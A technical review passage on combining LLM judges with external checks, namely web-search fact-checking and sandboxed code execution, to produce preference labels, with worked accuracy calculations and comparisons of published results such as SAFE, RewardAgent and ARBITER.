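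to the side it supports. For a check that is right 85% of the time, this comes to 1.73. Adding only 1 would treat the check as if it were right 73% of the time. The calculation requires the reward model's probabilities to be accurate, and reward models trained in other ways may use a different scale.

Developers can also fit the weights to labelled pairs. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* uses logistic regression to do this, combining the verdicts of nine judging methods. On three larger benchmarks, accuracy on test pairs stayed within 1.5 points of accuracy on the calibration pairs. On JudgeBench, which left fewer than 400 pairs for development, test accuracy was more than 9 points lower than calibration accuracy for both judge models tested. Fitted weights may therefore be unreliable when developers have only a few hundred ground-truth labels.

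### Letting the check override the judge

The simplest rule is to use the check's label whenever there is one, and the judge's label otherwise. Its accuracy depends on coverage, the share of pairs on which the check gives a usable result. Suppose that a judge is right on 70% of pairs, and that a check covers 60% of pairs and is right on 85% of those. The accuracy of the combined system is

0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70% = 79%

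This assumes that the judge is equally accurate on the pairs that the check covers and the pairs that it does not. If the judge were right on 80% of the covered pairs and 55% of the others, its average would still be 70%, but the combined system would reach only 73%, a gain of 3 points instead of 9. Developers therefore need to know the judge's accuracy on the covered pairs, not just its average over all pairs.

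The judge's label is still useful when the check overrides it, because a label is more likely to be correct when the two agree. If their errors are independent, both are right on 59.5% of the covered pairs (0.85 × 0.70) and both are wrong on 4.5% (0.15 × 0.30). They therefore agree on 64% of the pairs, and 93% of those shared labels are correct. When they disagree, the check is right 71% of the time, so it makes sense to follow the check on every covered pair. But a developer might use the agreed labels for training immediately and send the disagreements to an expert.

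The judge's errors and the check's errors are often not independent. A web page with the wrong opening date for the bridge could have been in the judge's training data and could also come up in a search. The same language model might misread both the response and the search results. The table keeps the example's accuracies fixed and changes only how often the judge and the check are both wrong.

| Both wrong, share of covered pairs | They agree on | Accuracy where they agree | Best possible accuracy over all pairs |
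|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (independent errors) | 64% | 93% | 85% |
| 10% | 75% | 87% | 82% |
| 15% (the judge shares all the check's errors) | 85% | 82% | 79% |

The override rule gives 79% in every row because the check is right on 85% of the covered pairs in each. As the judge shares more of the check's errors, their agreement becomes less useful, and a smarter way of combining them could add less. The last column shows the result if a final step always picked the right label when the judge and the check disagreed. That step could add 6 points to the override rule if the errors are independent, but nothing if the judge shares all of the check's errors.

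Real systems fall far short of choosing the best judging method for every pair. In the *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing* experiments on JudgeBench, at least one of the available methods was right on over 95% of pairs, yet the finished systems scored 70.7% with Qwen3 8B and 57.7% with Llama 3.1 8B. The 95% is a very inflated target, though, because a method can be right by chance. With only two possible labels, at least one of nine random guesses would be correct 99.8% of the time.

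Adding new evidence helped more than choosing between existing verdicts. A selector trained for Qwen3 8B scored only 60.2% on the test pairs, despite a gain of 4.8 points in development. The score rose to 70.7% when the researchers had the model solve each problem before seeing either response, then grade each response against that solution. The model's own solution is not an external check, and the score was not significantly better than the 66.7% from an ordinary prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The result still suggests that evidence produced without looking at the responses can correct errors that several versions of the same judge share.

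### Leaving the decision to a model

A model that reads a check's result in context might recognise when the check has failed for a reason unrelated to the response, which a fixed rule cannot do. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a related problem in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, Agent World Model, generates simulated apps in which AI agents practise tasks such as managing bookings. After each attempt, the system has to determine whether the agent completed the task.

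The researchers compared three ways of doing this. In the model-only version, a language model reads a record of what the agent did. In the program-only version, a program examines the agent's final answer and compares the app's database before and after the attempt. In the combined version, a model reads both the record and the program's findings, then decides. They used each method to train agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on three tool-use benchmarks. Each cell gives the three agents' scores in that order.

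| Benchmark | Model only | Program only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 51.9 / 55.5 / 65.4 | 55.7 / 60.0 / 65.0 | 64.5 / 65.9 / 70.2 |
| τ²-bench, first attempt | 15.7 / 26.4 / 31.0 | 14.9 / 29.6 / 29.5 | 22.6 / 33.5 / 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.7 / 10.6 / 10.6 | 6.2 / 5.6 / 8.4 | 6.7 / 11.2 / 12.3 |

The combined method came first in eight of the nine comparisons and tied with the model-only method in the other. Wang and colleagues describe the program-only method as better than the model-only one, but it scored higher in only three of the nine comparisons. It scored lower on MCP-Universe at every agent size, and on all three benchmarks with the largest agent.

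Two of their examples show why combining the methods can help. In one, an agent tried to create a routine in an app that was not working properly. The database looked the same before and after, so a strict program would have reported a failure, but the record showed that the agent had succeeded. In the other, an error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it instead of to the original. Every later step appeared to work, which could have fooled a model reading only the record, but the program found that the original event had not changed.

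The scores measure how well the trained agents performed, not how often each method judged an attempt correctly. The methods also differed in that only the combined version could give partial credit. The results therefore support having a model make the final decision, but they do not show how many more correct preference labels this would produce.

A model may also trust the evidence too much. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check the values an AI agent enters when it uses a tool, such as the ID of a car it wants to rent. In each of 257 cases, the researchers put the correct value in a list of search results with seven wrong ones. When the judges could see the correct value, they usually scored it above the wrong ones. When the researchers cut off the end of the list so that it showed a wrong value but not the correct one, all four judges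 tended to prefer the wrong value.

The researchers also gave the judges a written reference stating the expected value and its source, then replaced the correct value with a wrong one. On the two benchmarks where the wrong values came from real models' mistakes, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, depending on the judge and the benchmark, and acceptance of the wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points. Many of the judgments that changed had been correct before the judge saw any reference. On a third benchmark, where the researchers had created the wrong values by rule and the judges found them easier to spot, acceptance of wrong values rose by at most 20 points.

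A false result from a check could have the same effect in the Evaluation Agent. Its fact-checker marks each claim with a green tick or a red cross, so the final model receives a definite verdict even when it is wrong. The risk is probably greatest when the model has no memorised answer to compare with the result. Lee and colleagues found that judges often did not follow a false reference that contradicted what they had memorised, but a judge won't have memorised details such as the ID of a rental car. Ma and colleagues tested judges on single values, not pairs of responses. Those judges had at most 27 billion parameters, apart from one commercial scoring model of undisclosed size, and larger models may be less likely to accept a false result.

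Evidence can also mislead a judge if the system finds it by searching for the value being checked. In another test, Ma and colleagues searched the agent's earlier steps for that value and showed the judge the passages that contained it. Three of the judges accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values, while Qwen3.8-27B, the largest open model in the test, accepted 2. Web searches can have a similar problem. The query "Forth Bridge opened 1882" is likely to return pages that mention 1882, whether or not the bridge opened then. Searching "When did the Forth Bridge open?" instead does not favour either response.

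References worked best when a separate model wrote them from the full record without seeing the value under test. These references improved every judge on all three benchmarks, by 1.4 to 22.1 points on a scale where guessing gives 50. When the model writing the references could see the value, its references did better on one benchmark and worse on the other two, and the model named a wrong value as the expected one up to six times as often.

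Developers can test their own final step by reversing the check's results on some labelled pairs. If almost every label changes, the model is just following the check, and an override rule would give much the same labels without the extra model call. If almost none change, the check has little influence on the labels, and running it is mostly wasted effort.

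## Checking factual claims by web search

A fact-checker has to turn two long responses into questions that a search engine can answer. It can check every claim in both responses, or only the claims on which the responses differ. This choice determines the number of searches, and it may affect accuracy more than the search results do.

### Splitting a response into atomic facts

Many fact-checkers for long answers build on SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024 together with the LongFact prompts. SAFE works on atomic facts, which are single claims split out of a longer text:

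1. A language model splits the response into atomic facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with a name.
3. It discards facts that are irrelevant to the prompt.
4. It writes search queries for each remaining fact and collects the results from Google.
5. It rates the fact as supported or not supported by those results.

Findeis and colleagues adapted SAFE to compare pairs of responses by removing its relevance check. They consider the truth of every fact relevant to the comparison, and they let the model judge in the final step which facts matter most. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites evidence that the relevance check removes relevant facts by mistake.

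In the adapted version, the model decides how many searches each fact needs, up to a default limit of three. It then gives a short justification and a verdict of true or false, with no third option for facts that the search results do not settle.

### The Leaning Tower of Pisa, step by step

One pair of responses in LongFact pairwise answers a question about the Tower of Pisa's architectural inspiration, and Findeis and colleagues give "Text B" as the correct label.

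Splitting each text by hand gives about 23 facts, although a model might produce more or fewer. The rewriting step turns Text A's statement about "the final design" into "The final design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa had nine storeys, including the bell chamber." The words "including the bell chamber" matter because some descriptions count seven storeys and a separate bell chamber. If the rewriting step dropped those words from Text B's claim of eight storeys, the checker could reject a correct fact.

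Most of the facts are true and do not help to choose between the texts. For instance, both texts give 1173 as the start of construction and 1372 as the end. The table lists the facts most likely to decide the label, with the verdict a careful checker should reach on each.

| Fact | Text | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The tower has nine storeys, including the bell chamber | A | False; it has eight |
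| Sabotage may have contributed to the lean | A | False; the cause was soft ground |
| The lean had reached about 5.5 degrees by the early 21st century | A | False; engineers had reduced it to about 4 degrees by 2001 |
| The tower has eight storeys, including the bell chamber | B | True |
| The last bell was installed in 1377 | B | False; the largest bell dates from the 1650s |

The final model would receive three red crosses for Text A and one for Text B, so it should choose Text B. But Text A might avoid two of those crosses. A search could easily return an old page that gives the lean as 5.5 degrees, and the checker might accept "may have contributed" as too vague to reject. Each text would then have one cross, and the model would have to weigh the claim about the number of storeys against the one about the date of a bell.

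### Checking only the differences

RewardAgent, from Peng and colleagues, avoids most of this work. Its factual check has four steps:

1. A language model reads both responses and lists the most significant contradictions between them.
2. It writes one search query for each contradiction.
3. The system collects evidence from Google or from the model's own memory.
4. The model reads the evidence and both responses, then scores each response for accuracy.

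The two texts in the Pisa pair directly contradict each other only on the number of storeys. They also give different heights, but Text A's 60 metres is the intended height and Text B's 56 metres is the actual one. A single query, such as "How many storeys does the Leaning Tower of Pisa have?", should therefore be enough.

| | Checking every fact | Checking the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to check | 46 | 1 contradiction |
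| Web searches | 46 to 138 | 1 |
| Model calls, not counting those that write queries | 94 | 2 |

The figures for checking every fact are based on at least one search per fact. The 94 model calls consist of two to split the texts, 46 to rewrite the facts and 46 to judge them.

Checking fewer claims can also make the label more accurate, because every extra check is another chance to reject a correct claim. Suppose each text makes 23 claims, Text A contains one error and Text B none, and the checker rejects 90% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones. If its mistakes are independent, it will reject about one correct claim per text on average. Choosing the text with fewer rejected claims, and guessing when they tie, would give the correct label only 72% of the time. Checking just the two versions of the disputed claim would raise this to 92.5%, provided the model had identified the right claim.

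This method overlooks claims that only one response makes. In the Pisa pair, it would probably miss both the sabotage and the date of the last bell. Missing the wrong date does no harm here, because the error is in the better text, but a response could contain several made-up claims that the other response never contradicts. If both responses make the same mistake, the label can still be correct, but a model trained on it will learn from a preferred response that contains the mistake.

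### What search itself adds

Findeis and colleagues added the fact-checker to two GPT-4o judges and tested them on LongFact pairwise. The simple judge's score rose from 63% to 81%, and the Arena-Hard judge's rose from 78% to 80%. The final scores are so close because almost all the labels are the same. The researchers reused the same tool runs for both and changed only the fallback judge, which labelled about 2% of the pairs, so they effectively tested one tool-using judge that scored about 80%.

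Peng and colleagues tested the contribution of search more directly by running RewardAgent once with evidence from Google and once with evidence from the language model's own memory.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini, memory | GPT-4o mini, search | Llama 3 8B, memory | Llama 3 8B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 68.2% | 60.7% | 52.9% | 55.2% |
| RM-Bench chat, normal | 86.0% | 84.2% | 79.3% | 76.0% |
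| RM-Bench chat, hard | 60.2% | 59.7% | 53.5% | 49.9% |

Search lowered the score in five of the six comparisons. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained noise or irrelevant information. The largest drop, 7.5 points on JudgeBench, is about 12 of the 154 knowledge pairs. This drop would pass the paired test described earlier only if search changed no more than about 30 labels in total.

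The results on IFBench are another reason for caution. IFBench tests whether responses follow instructions, so search should have little effect on accuracy. Yet with GPT-4o mini, switching to search lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on the easiest pairs and raised it by 11.3 points on those of medium difficulty. Much of this change is probably random variation between runs.

A further experiment suggests that the steps of the factual check were useful even without outside evidence. When the researchers replaced a version of the check that used only the model's memory with a single score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 52.9%. When they had already replaced the requirements check in the same way, it fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. Isolating the contradiction, recalling evidence about it and comparing the responses therefore added about 7 to 15 points. *AgentV-RL* (2026)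 found a similar pattern in mathematics, where a structured checking procedure clearly outperformed its base model without a tool and improved further with one.

The two studies support making a judge examine specific claims, but they leave the value of search uncertain. Findeis and colleagues do not report results for a version of their fact-checker that used memory instead of search, so their gain could come partly from having GPT-4o consider each fact separately. GPT-4o with search but no scaffold showed no notable gain, which is consistent with this. Peng and colleagues isolated the effect of search, but JudgeBench's knowledge pairs come from university-level exam questions, many of which require reasoning that a web page is unlikely to supply. Running the full fact-checker on LongFact with and without search would be a better test.

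Experiments on single claims give stronger evidence that outside text helps. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Professional annotators marked whether web evidence supported each claim, refuted it or left it unsettled. Six models then judged the 1,738 claims that could be true or false. Their scores are macro-F1, which weights the three verdicts equally, and random guessing would score about 0.31. GPT-5.1 scored 0.549 from memory and 0.700 with up to ten web pages per claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 0.600 to 0.705.

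A live search would probably help less, because the researchers had collected the pages in advance and trimmed the page with the deciding passage so that the excerpt included it.

Search also seems to help more with newer claims. In *CANDY* (2025), people used GPT-4o to check claims from Chinese misinformation. Averaged over four groups of participants, adding web search raised accuracy by 1.8 points on claims from before GPT-4o's training cut-off and by 3.6 points on later ones. This difference is suggestive at best, because there were only 70 claims from each period. Search made a much larger difference in *RW-Post* (2025), where removing text retrieval from a system that checks posts with text and images cut its accuracy from 57% to 37%. Search probably helps most with recent or obscure facts and least with facts the judge already knows or has to work out.

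### How accurate current fact-checkers are

Reported accuracy depends heavily on how much work the checker has to do. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared sentences from news summaries with the original articles and agreed with human labels on 94% of 880 sentences. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), a set of models including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of 102 claims. Niwa and colleagues studied harder claims. Even when given a long excerpt from the page that settled the claim, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 74.6% of them and GPT-5.1 on 74.1%.

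Part of the disagreement arises because human judges disagree with each other. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited 300 verdicts from VeriScore, a successor to SAFE that extracts only verifiable claims and compares each with ten search results. The two human auditors agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%.

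However, VeriScore was much more reliable when it accepted a claim than when it rejected one. Where both auditors agreed, it was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If the same rates held for the Pisa pair, about one of Text A's three red crosses would be wrong.

Niwa and colleagues also found that the four smaller models, with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters, did much worse when given the original question and full response alongside the claim. One of them, LLM-jp-4, went from accepting 54% of claims to accepting 93%, apparently because it treated the surrounding text as evidence. The performance of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell far less. Developers should be able to avoid the problem by giving a small model only the self-contained fact and the search results, as the adapted SAFE procedure does in its last step.

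All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question (67% for Claude Sonnet 5) than on supporting details (77%). Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so a high average can hide errors on the claims that should count most towards a preference label. Developers could run extra searches on these claims or send them to a stronger model.

### Poor sources and claims that no page settles

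Several search results may repeat the same mistaken source. *EchoSpec* (2026) calls such pages echoes, and finds that AI search agents weigh evidence well once they have it but often stop before reaching the original source. When the researchers deleted that source, every model tested declined to answer only 5 to 10 percentage points more often, although the increase should have been much larger.

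One remedy is to limit which websites count as evidence. Niwa and colleagues accepted pages from 1,397 domains, including those of government bodies, universities and newspapers. They left out two fact-checking sites because those sites might already have published a verdict on the claim.

However, a narrow choice of sources causes more true claims to fail the check. Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims from AI-written biographies against each person's Wikipedia article. The share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

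Many claims can't be settled even with good sources. In the study by Niwa and colleagues, annotators could neither confirm nor refute 29.2% of the claims, although all but two claims had at least one page to inspect. At that rate, about seven of the 23 facts in a text like the Pisa ones would remain unsettled. The rate is probably lower for ordinary encyclopedic facts, because the claims in the study came from questions about misleading information.

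Findeis and colleagues' fact-checker has to mark every claim as true or false. It is prompted to judge whether the search results support the claim, so it is likely to mark a claim false when the results don't settle it. This penalizes a response for including accurate but obscure details. A third verdict, "not settled", would let the final model distinguish unsettled claims from false ones. Developers would still have to decide how to treat a response with many unsettled claims, because invented details are often impossible to look up too.

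### True statements that mislead

Checking claims one by one can't reveal what a response leaves out. Suppose Text A had correctly said that the tower leaned 5.5 degrees in 1990 but nothing about its lean since. The claim would pass the check, but a reader might think the tower still leans that far.

*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) had groups of AI agents discuss news stories and ethical cases, then counted how many of the original facts survived. A language model judged whether the surviving facts would seriously mislead a reader. This was less likely when more facts survived, but the correlation was weak (−0.31 for news and −0.26 for ethics). Losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence could make the rest misleading even when many facts remained.

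The order of true statements can also mislead. "The tower began to lean, and work stopped" suggests that work stopped because of the lean, while "Work stopped, and the tower began to lean" suggests that stopping work caused the lean. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tested checkers on texts whose true statements had been rearranged to mislead. Both claim-by-claim checkers and models that read the whole text scored below 65% on AUC-ROC, which here is the chance that a checker rates an honest text above a rearranged one (guessing gives 50%). The paper's own method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the individual facts.

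*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges this limit, because readers can infer something false from a claim that is logically sound. It also found no established rule for splitting a claim into atomic facts without changing whether it is true. The final model in the Evaluation Agent reads both responses in full and might detect a misleading order, but a list of claims marked correct could make it less likely to check for one.

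### Counts that reward long or trivial answers

Developers who want a score for each response, not just a list of verdicts, have to decide how much length should count. SAFE's usual measure is F1@K. If a response has T facts and S of them are supported, then

P = S / T

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of a response's facts that are supported. R rewards detail until the response has K supported facts, and the developer chooses K. The choice of K can reverse a label, as these made-up responses show.

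| Response | Supported facts | All facts | F1@20 | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 20 | 25 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Short | 5 | 5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The long response wins with K = 20, despite its five unsupported facts, but the short one wins with K = 5. If the user asked only for the year the tower was completed, even a K of 5 would be too high.

Using precision (P) alone has the opposite problem, because it can favor answers that contain few supported facts. Of the models that Amatya and colleagues tested, the one with the highest precision on biographies (37%) gave one-sentence answers with an average of only 0.4 supported facts.

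Neither measure accounts for relevance, so a response can score higher by including true statements that do not address the prompt. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36% to 46% of biographies by models that wrote long answers. Excluding filler lowered those models' precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general prompts.

These figures may overstate the problem because the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A developer who restores SAFE's relevance check could pass the removed claims to the final model with a warning instead of deleting them.

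Even the number of facts in a response is uncertain. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted the same list of claims both times for fewer than half of them. A preference label should therefore not depend on one response having one or two more supported facts than the other.

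## Checking code by running it

If someone knows the right output for a given input, running a program shows whether it produces that output. This can be firmer evidence than a web search, which may leave a claim unsettled.

### From two programs to a label

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Both responses sort the list first. Response A returns the middle number, or the mean of the two middle numbers when the list has an even length. Response B always returns a single number from the list, taking the upper of the two middle ones when the length is even. A checking system can label the pair in five steps:

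1. Isolate the programs. Each one runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with limits on time and memory and no access to the network or to other files. Otherwise an endless loop could block the system, or a careless program could delete data.
2. Obtain tests. A test is an input together with the expected output.
3. Run both programs on the same tests.
4. Read the results. A wrong output, a crash or a timeout counts against a program, but a failure caused by the sandbox, such as a missing library, does not.
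5. Turn the results into a label. If only one program passes every test, it wins. If both pass or both fail, the pair is undecided and needs another method, such as the fallback judge.

The choice of tests determines whether the fault shows up.

| Input | Correct median | Response A | Response B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Undecided |
| 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Undecided |
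| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | A wins |

If a language model wrote the last test and mistakenly gave 3 as the expected output, Response A would fail and Response B would pass, so this one error would reverse the label.

The sandbox also has to match the environment the programs were written for. In the APPS pair that Findeis and colleagues give as an example, the working solution converts a string of digits to an integer. The problem allows strings of nearly 200,000 digits, but recent versions of Python raise an error by default when converting more than 4,300 digits, so the solution could crash on a large test even though its logic is sound.

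The Evaluation Agent departs from step 3 by running its code tool separately on each response, so it may use different tests for the two programs. The tool's prompt presents the response as a student's code and instructs the model to think of unit tests (short tests of a single piece of code) and run them. Only the tool's last conclusion reaches the final step, so the model that picks the winner can't detect whether a test had the wrong expected output.

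### Where the tests come from

Ordinary preference data lacks the human-written tests that programming contests and software projects often supply, which limits judges that depend on such tests. Themis, the tool-using reward model from 2023, needs unit tests for each pair before its code tool can give a useful answer. Findeis and colleagues think the lack of tests probably hurt its scores in their experiments.

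A judge can write its own tests for any prompt, but it then has to work out the expected outputs, and may repeat the misunderstanding it was meant to detect. A program's author is an especially poor source of tests for it. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch (a proposed change to existing software) meant to make the web framework Django reject any value other than true or false. An AI agent added a check for this and wrote its own test, but the patched code still accepted the integer 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to true.

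Guo and colleagues first run each generated test on the software without the patch. They keep the test only if it fails because the requested behaviour is missing, rather than because of a set-up problem. They then run the remaining tests on the patched version. This removes tests that would pass whatever the patch did, but it can't remove tests that expect the wrong behaviour.

A third approach is to search for one input that breaks a particular program. The judge reads the code, suspects a fault and constructs an input to trigger it. When comparing two programs, the system can also run both on thousands of random inputs and look for one on which they disagree. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Verdict* that a disagreement does not reveal which program is wrong. But it does reduce the judge's work. For the pair of median programs, the judge would only have to find the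 median of one short list, or compute it with a slow but simple program.

### A failure proves more than a pass

A valid breaking input is an input that the task allows but that makes the program give a wrong answer, crash or run out of time. One such input is enough to prove that the program is faulty, while passing a test proves only that the program handles the input in that test.

If a fault affects a share q of the possible inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

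(1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault affects one input in 1,000, a hundred random tests would miss it 90% of the time, and reducing the chance of missing it to 5% would take about 3,000 tests. Some faults affect so few inputs that random testing will practically never find them.

Deng and colleagues give two examples of faulty contest programs that scored full marks on the official tests. In one problem, up to 200,000 cows play a version of rock, paper, scissors. The program groups cows with the same strategy, then runs a loop whose length is the square of the group's size. If all 200,000 cows have the same strategy, the loop takes 40 billion steps and exceeds the time limit. The other program uses zero to mean "no minimum set", although zero is also a legal minimum, and a three-line input makes it fail.

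Faulty programs that pass the standard tests are not rare in competitive programming. One part of UOJ-Bench, a benchmark of real contest submissions, consists of 1,046 programs that passed these tests before other users found inputs that made them fail.

Guo and colleagues' results show the same asymmetry in generated tests. Rejecting a patch that failed a test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time. Only about a third of the patches in their main set were correct, so passing a test was almost no evidence that a patch was correct.

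A failed test proves that code is wrong only if the test's input is legal and its expected output is correct. Deng and colleagues asked experienced competitive programmers to write a validator that rejects illegal inputs for each of their 39 problems. They took the expected output from an official solution, and wrote custom programs to check answers to the six problems that have more than one correct answer. A developer labelling ordinary chat responses has none of these safeguards, so a failed test is strong evidence of a fault, but someone may still have to check the test.

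### What happens to undecided pairs

Suppose each pair contains one correct and one faulty program. The tests catch 80% of the faulty programs and wrongly fail 5% of the correct ones, and the two kinds of error are independent.

| | Faulty program fails (80%) | Faulty program passes (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program passes (95%) | 76%: right label | 19%: undecided |
| Correct program fails (5%) | 4%: undecided | 1%: wrong label |

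The tests order 76% of pairs correctly, reverse 1% and leave 23% undecided. If the fallback judge is right on a share f of the undecided pairs, overall agreement is 76% + 23% × f. A judge that is right 40% of the time would bring the total to 85.2%, which is worse than the 87.5% expected from tossing a coin. A judge that is right 90% of the time would bring it to 96.7%.

Developers should measure f on the undecided pairs themselves, because faults that the tests miss are probably also harder for a judge to notice. If f is below 50%, they can record those pairs as ties or drop them.

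Guo and colleagues built a system that checks patches with generated tests and static analysis, which looks for errors without running the code. If these checks are inconclusive, a language model decides. On 121 attempts by an agent using GPT-5.4, the system caught 76% of the defective patches but also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. Most of the false rejections happened when the language model had to decide, which made that final step a serious weakness. When the researchers gave six models the official test results instead, two of them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, classified all 122 attempts in the test set correctly, so the hard part was getting tests as reliable as the official ones.

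More tests catch more faults but, like extra fact-checks, also produce more false fails. If each generated test has a 1% chance of a wrong expected output, a set of five tests will include at least one mistake about 5% of the time, and a set of fifty about 39% of the time. This makes it risky to reject a program for a single failure when there are many generated tests. A system could recheck the expected output of each failed test before counting it.

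Wrong tests can also violate the independence assumption. In the median example, the same wrong test fails the correct program and passes the faulty one, so reversals may be more common than the 1% in the table.

### Results on APPS and HumanEval

Running the programs produced the largest gains in the experiments by Findeis and colleagues. On APPS competition pairwise, the judges without tools did worse than chance. The code tool raised the Arena-Hard judge from 38% to 72% and a judge built on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31% to 71%.

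Some of this improvement probably came from overriding the judges' apparent preference for GPT-4's style. Coin tosses would have scored 50%, compared with the Arena-Hard judge's 38%, so 12 of the 34 points it gained required no information about the code. The other 22 points are better evidence that running the programs helped. For the GPT-3.5 Turbo judge, the corresponding figures are 19 and 21 points.

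Even 22 points may overstate what a tool would add when style gives no clues, since a judge without the bias might score well above 50% just by reading the code. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *JURIST*. They had judges choose among programs that one model, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, wrote for 131 recent contest problems. Their own judge, also called JURIST, has only 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on unit test results, but it runs no code when it judges. On problems with both passing and failing candidates, it picked a passing program 90.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for random choice.

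Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no special training for the task, did slightly better. The published scores imply that about 31 problems had mixed candidates and that Sonnet chose wrongly on only one. That is too few problems to rank the judges, but enough to show that judges without tools can do far better than they did on APPS.

The Evaluation Agent's 72% is also well below the 87.5% that the illustrative tests would reach with a coin toss. Either its tests were weaker, or the final model's labels sometimes contradicted the test results.

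The tool lowered agreement by up to 9 points on the easy HumanEval pairs, where there were almost no errors to correct. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the code interpreter added noise. The tests in the worked example would not cause such a fall, because they reverse the labels of only 1% of pairs and the fallback judge makes the rest of the errors. The tool must have reversed many more labels, or the final model must have handled undecided pairs worse than the original judge did.

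Programming languages may be part of the explanation. The HumanEval pairs cover several languages, but OpenAI's code interpreter is built to run Python. The model might have to translate programs in other languages into Python first, and the tests would then check the translation rather than the original. Checking Python pairs separately would show whether this was the cause.

### ARBITER and the strongest judges without tools

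The best recent evidence on running code to check it comes from ARBITER, a checking model that Deng and colleagues presented in October 2026. ARBITER receives a problem and one program, and can write and run its own tests in a sandbox, without access to the official tests or a reference solution. It then submits a verdict, a diagnosis and, if it suspects a fault that an input could trigger, a short script that generates such an input. A separate system checks whether the input is valid and breaks the program.

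The researchers built USACO-Judge from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad to measure the accuracy of the verdicts. It contains 900 programs by five language models and five human programmers. Two-thirds of the programs are faulty, so a judge that rejected everything would score 66.7%.

ARBITER is a trained version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. With the same tools, training raised verdict accuracy on USACO-Judge from 71.41% to 87.41%. It also raised the share of faulty programs broken by a valid input from 40.61% to 62.67% across USACO-Judge and UOJ-Bench combined. The paper reports accuracy separately for easy and hard problems, and the table gives their average, weighted by the number of programs.

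| Model | Runs code | Verdict accuracy, USACO-Judge | Faults exposed, both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | No | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Yes | 71.4% | 40.6% |
| ARBITER | Yes | 87.4% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 70.6% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 83.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 86.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 91.9% | 81.5% |

GPT-5.5 beat ARBITER on both measures without running any code. Claude Opus 4.8 had slightly lower verdict accuracy than ARBITER but exposed more faults. A developer who can afford one of these models may therefore gain more from using it as the judge than from letting a small judge run code in a sandbox, although both models cost far more per program.

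The researchers did not test GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 with tools, so execution might still help a strong judge. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained nearly 13 points from tools without any extra training. A strong judge could also read the code, propose an input that breaks it, and confirm the failure in a sandbox, which would take less compute than a long series of tests. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the base version of Qwen3.6 all wrote some of the programs in USACO-Judge, so self-preference may have affected their scores.

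Tools also changed the kind of error that the untrained Qwen model made. When it couldn't run code, it rejected most programs, whether faulty or correct. It rejected 87.6% of programs on the hard part of UOJ-Bench, where every program is faulty, but accepted only 24.6% of the correct programs on the hard problems in USACO-Judge. With tools, it accepted 61.4% of the correct programs but rejected only 67.4% of the faulty ones, probably because it relied too much on passing tests. ARBITER did better than Qwen with tools on both measures, rejecting 83.4% of the faulty programs and accepting 67.3% of the correct ones.

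These verdicts each judge a single program, but a preference label compares two. On the hard USACO problems, ARBITER's published rates imply that it wrongly accepts about 7% of faulty programs. If its verdicts on the two programs in a pair were independent, it would order 63% of pairs correctly, reverse 2% and leave 35% undecided. Breaking ties at random would raise the share ordered correctly to about 80%. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives about 88%.

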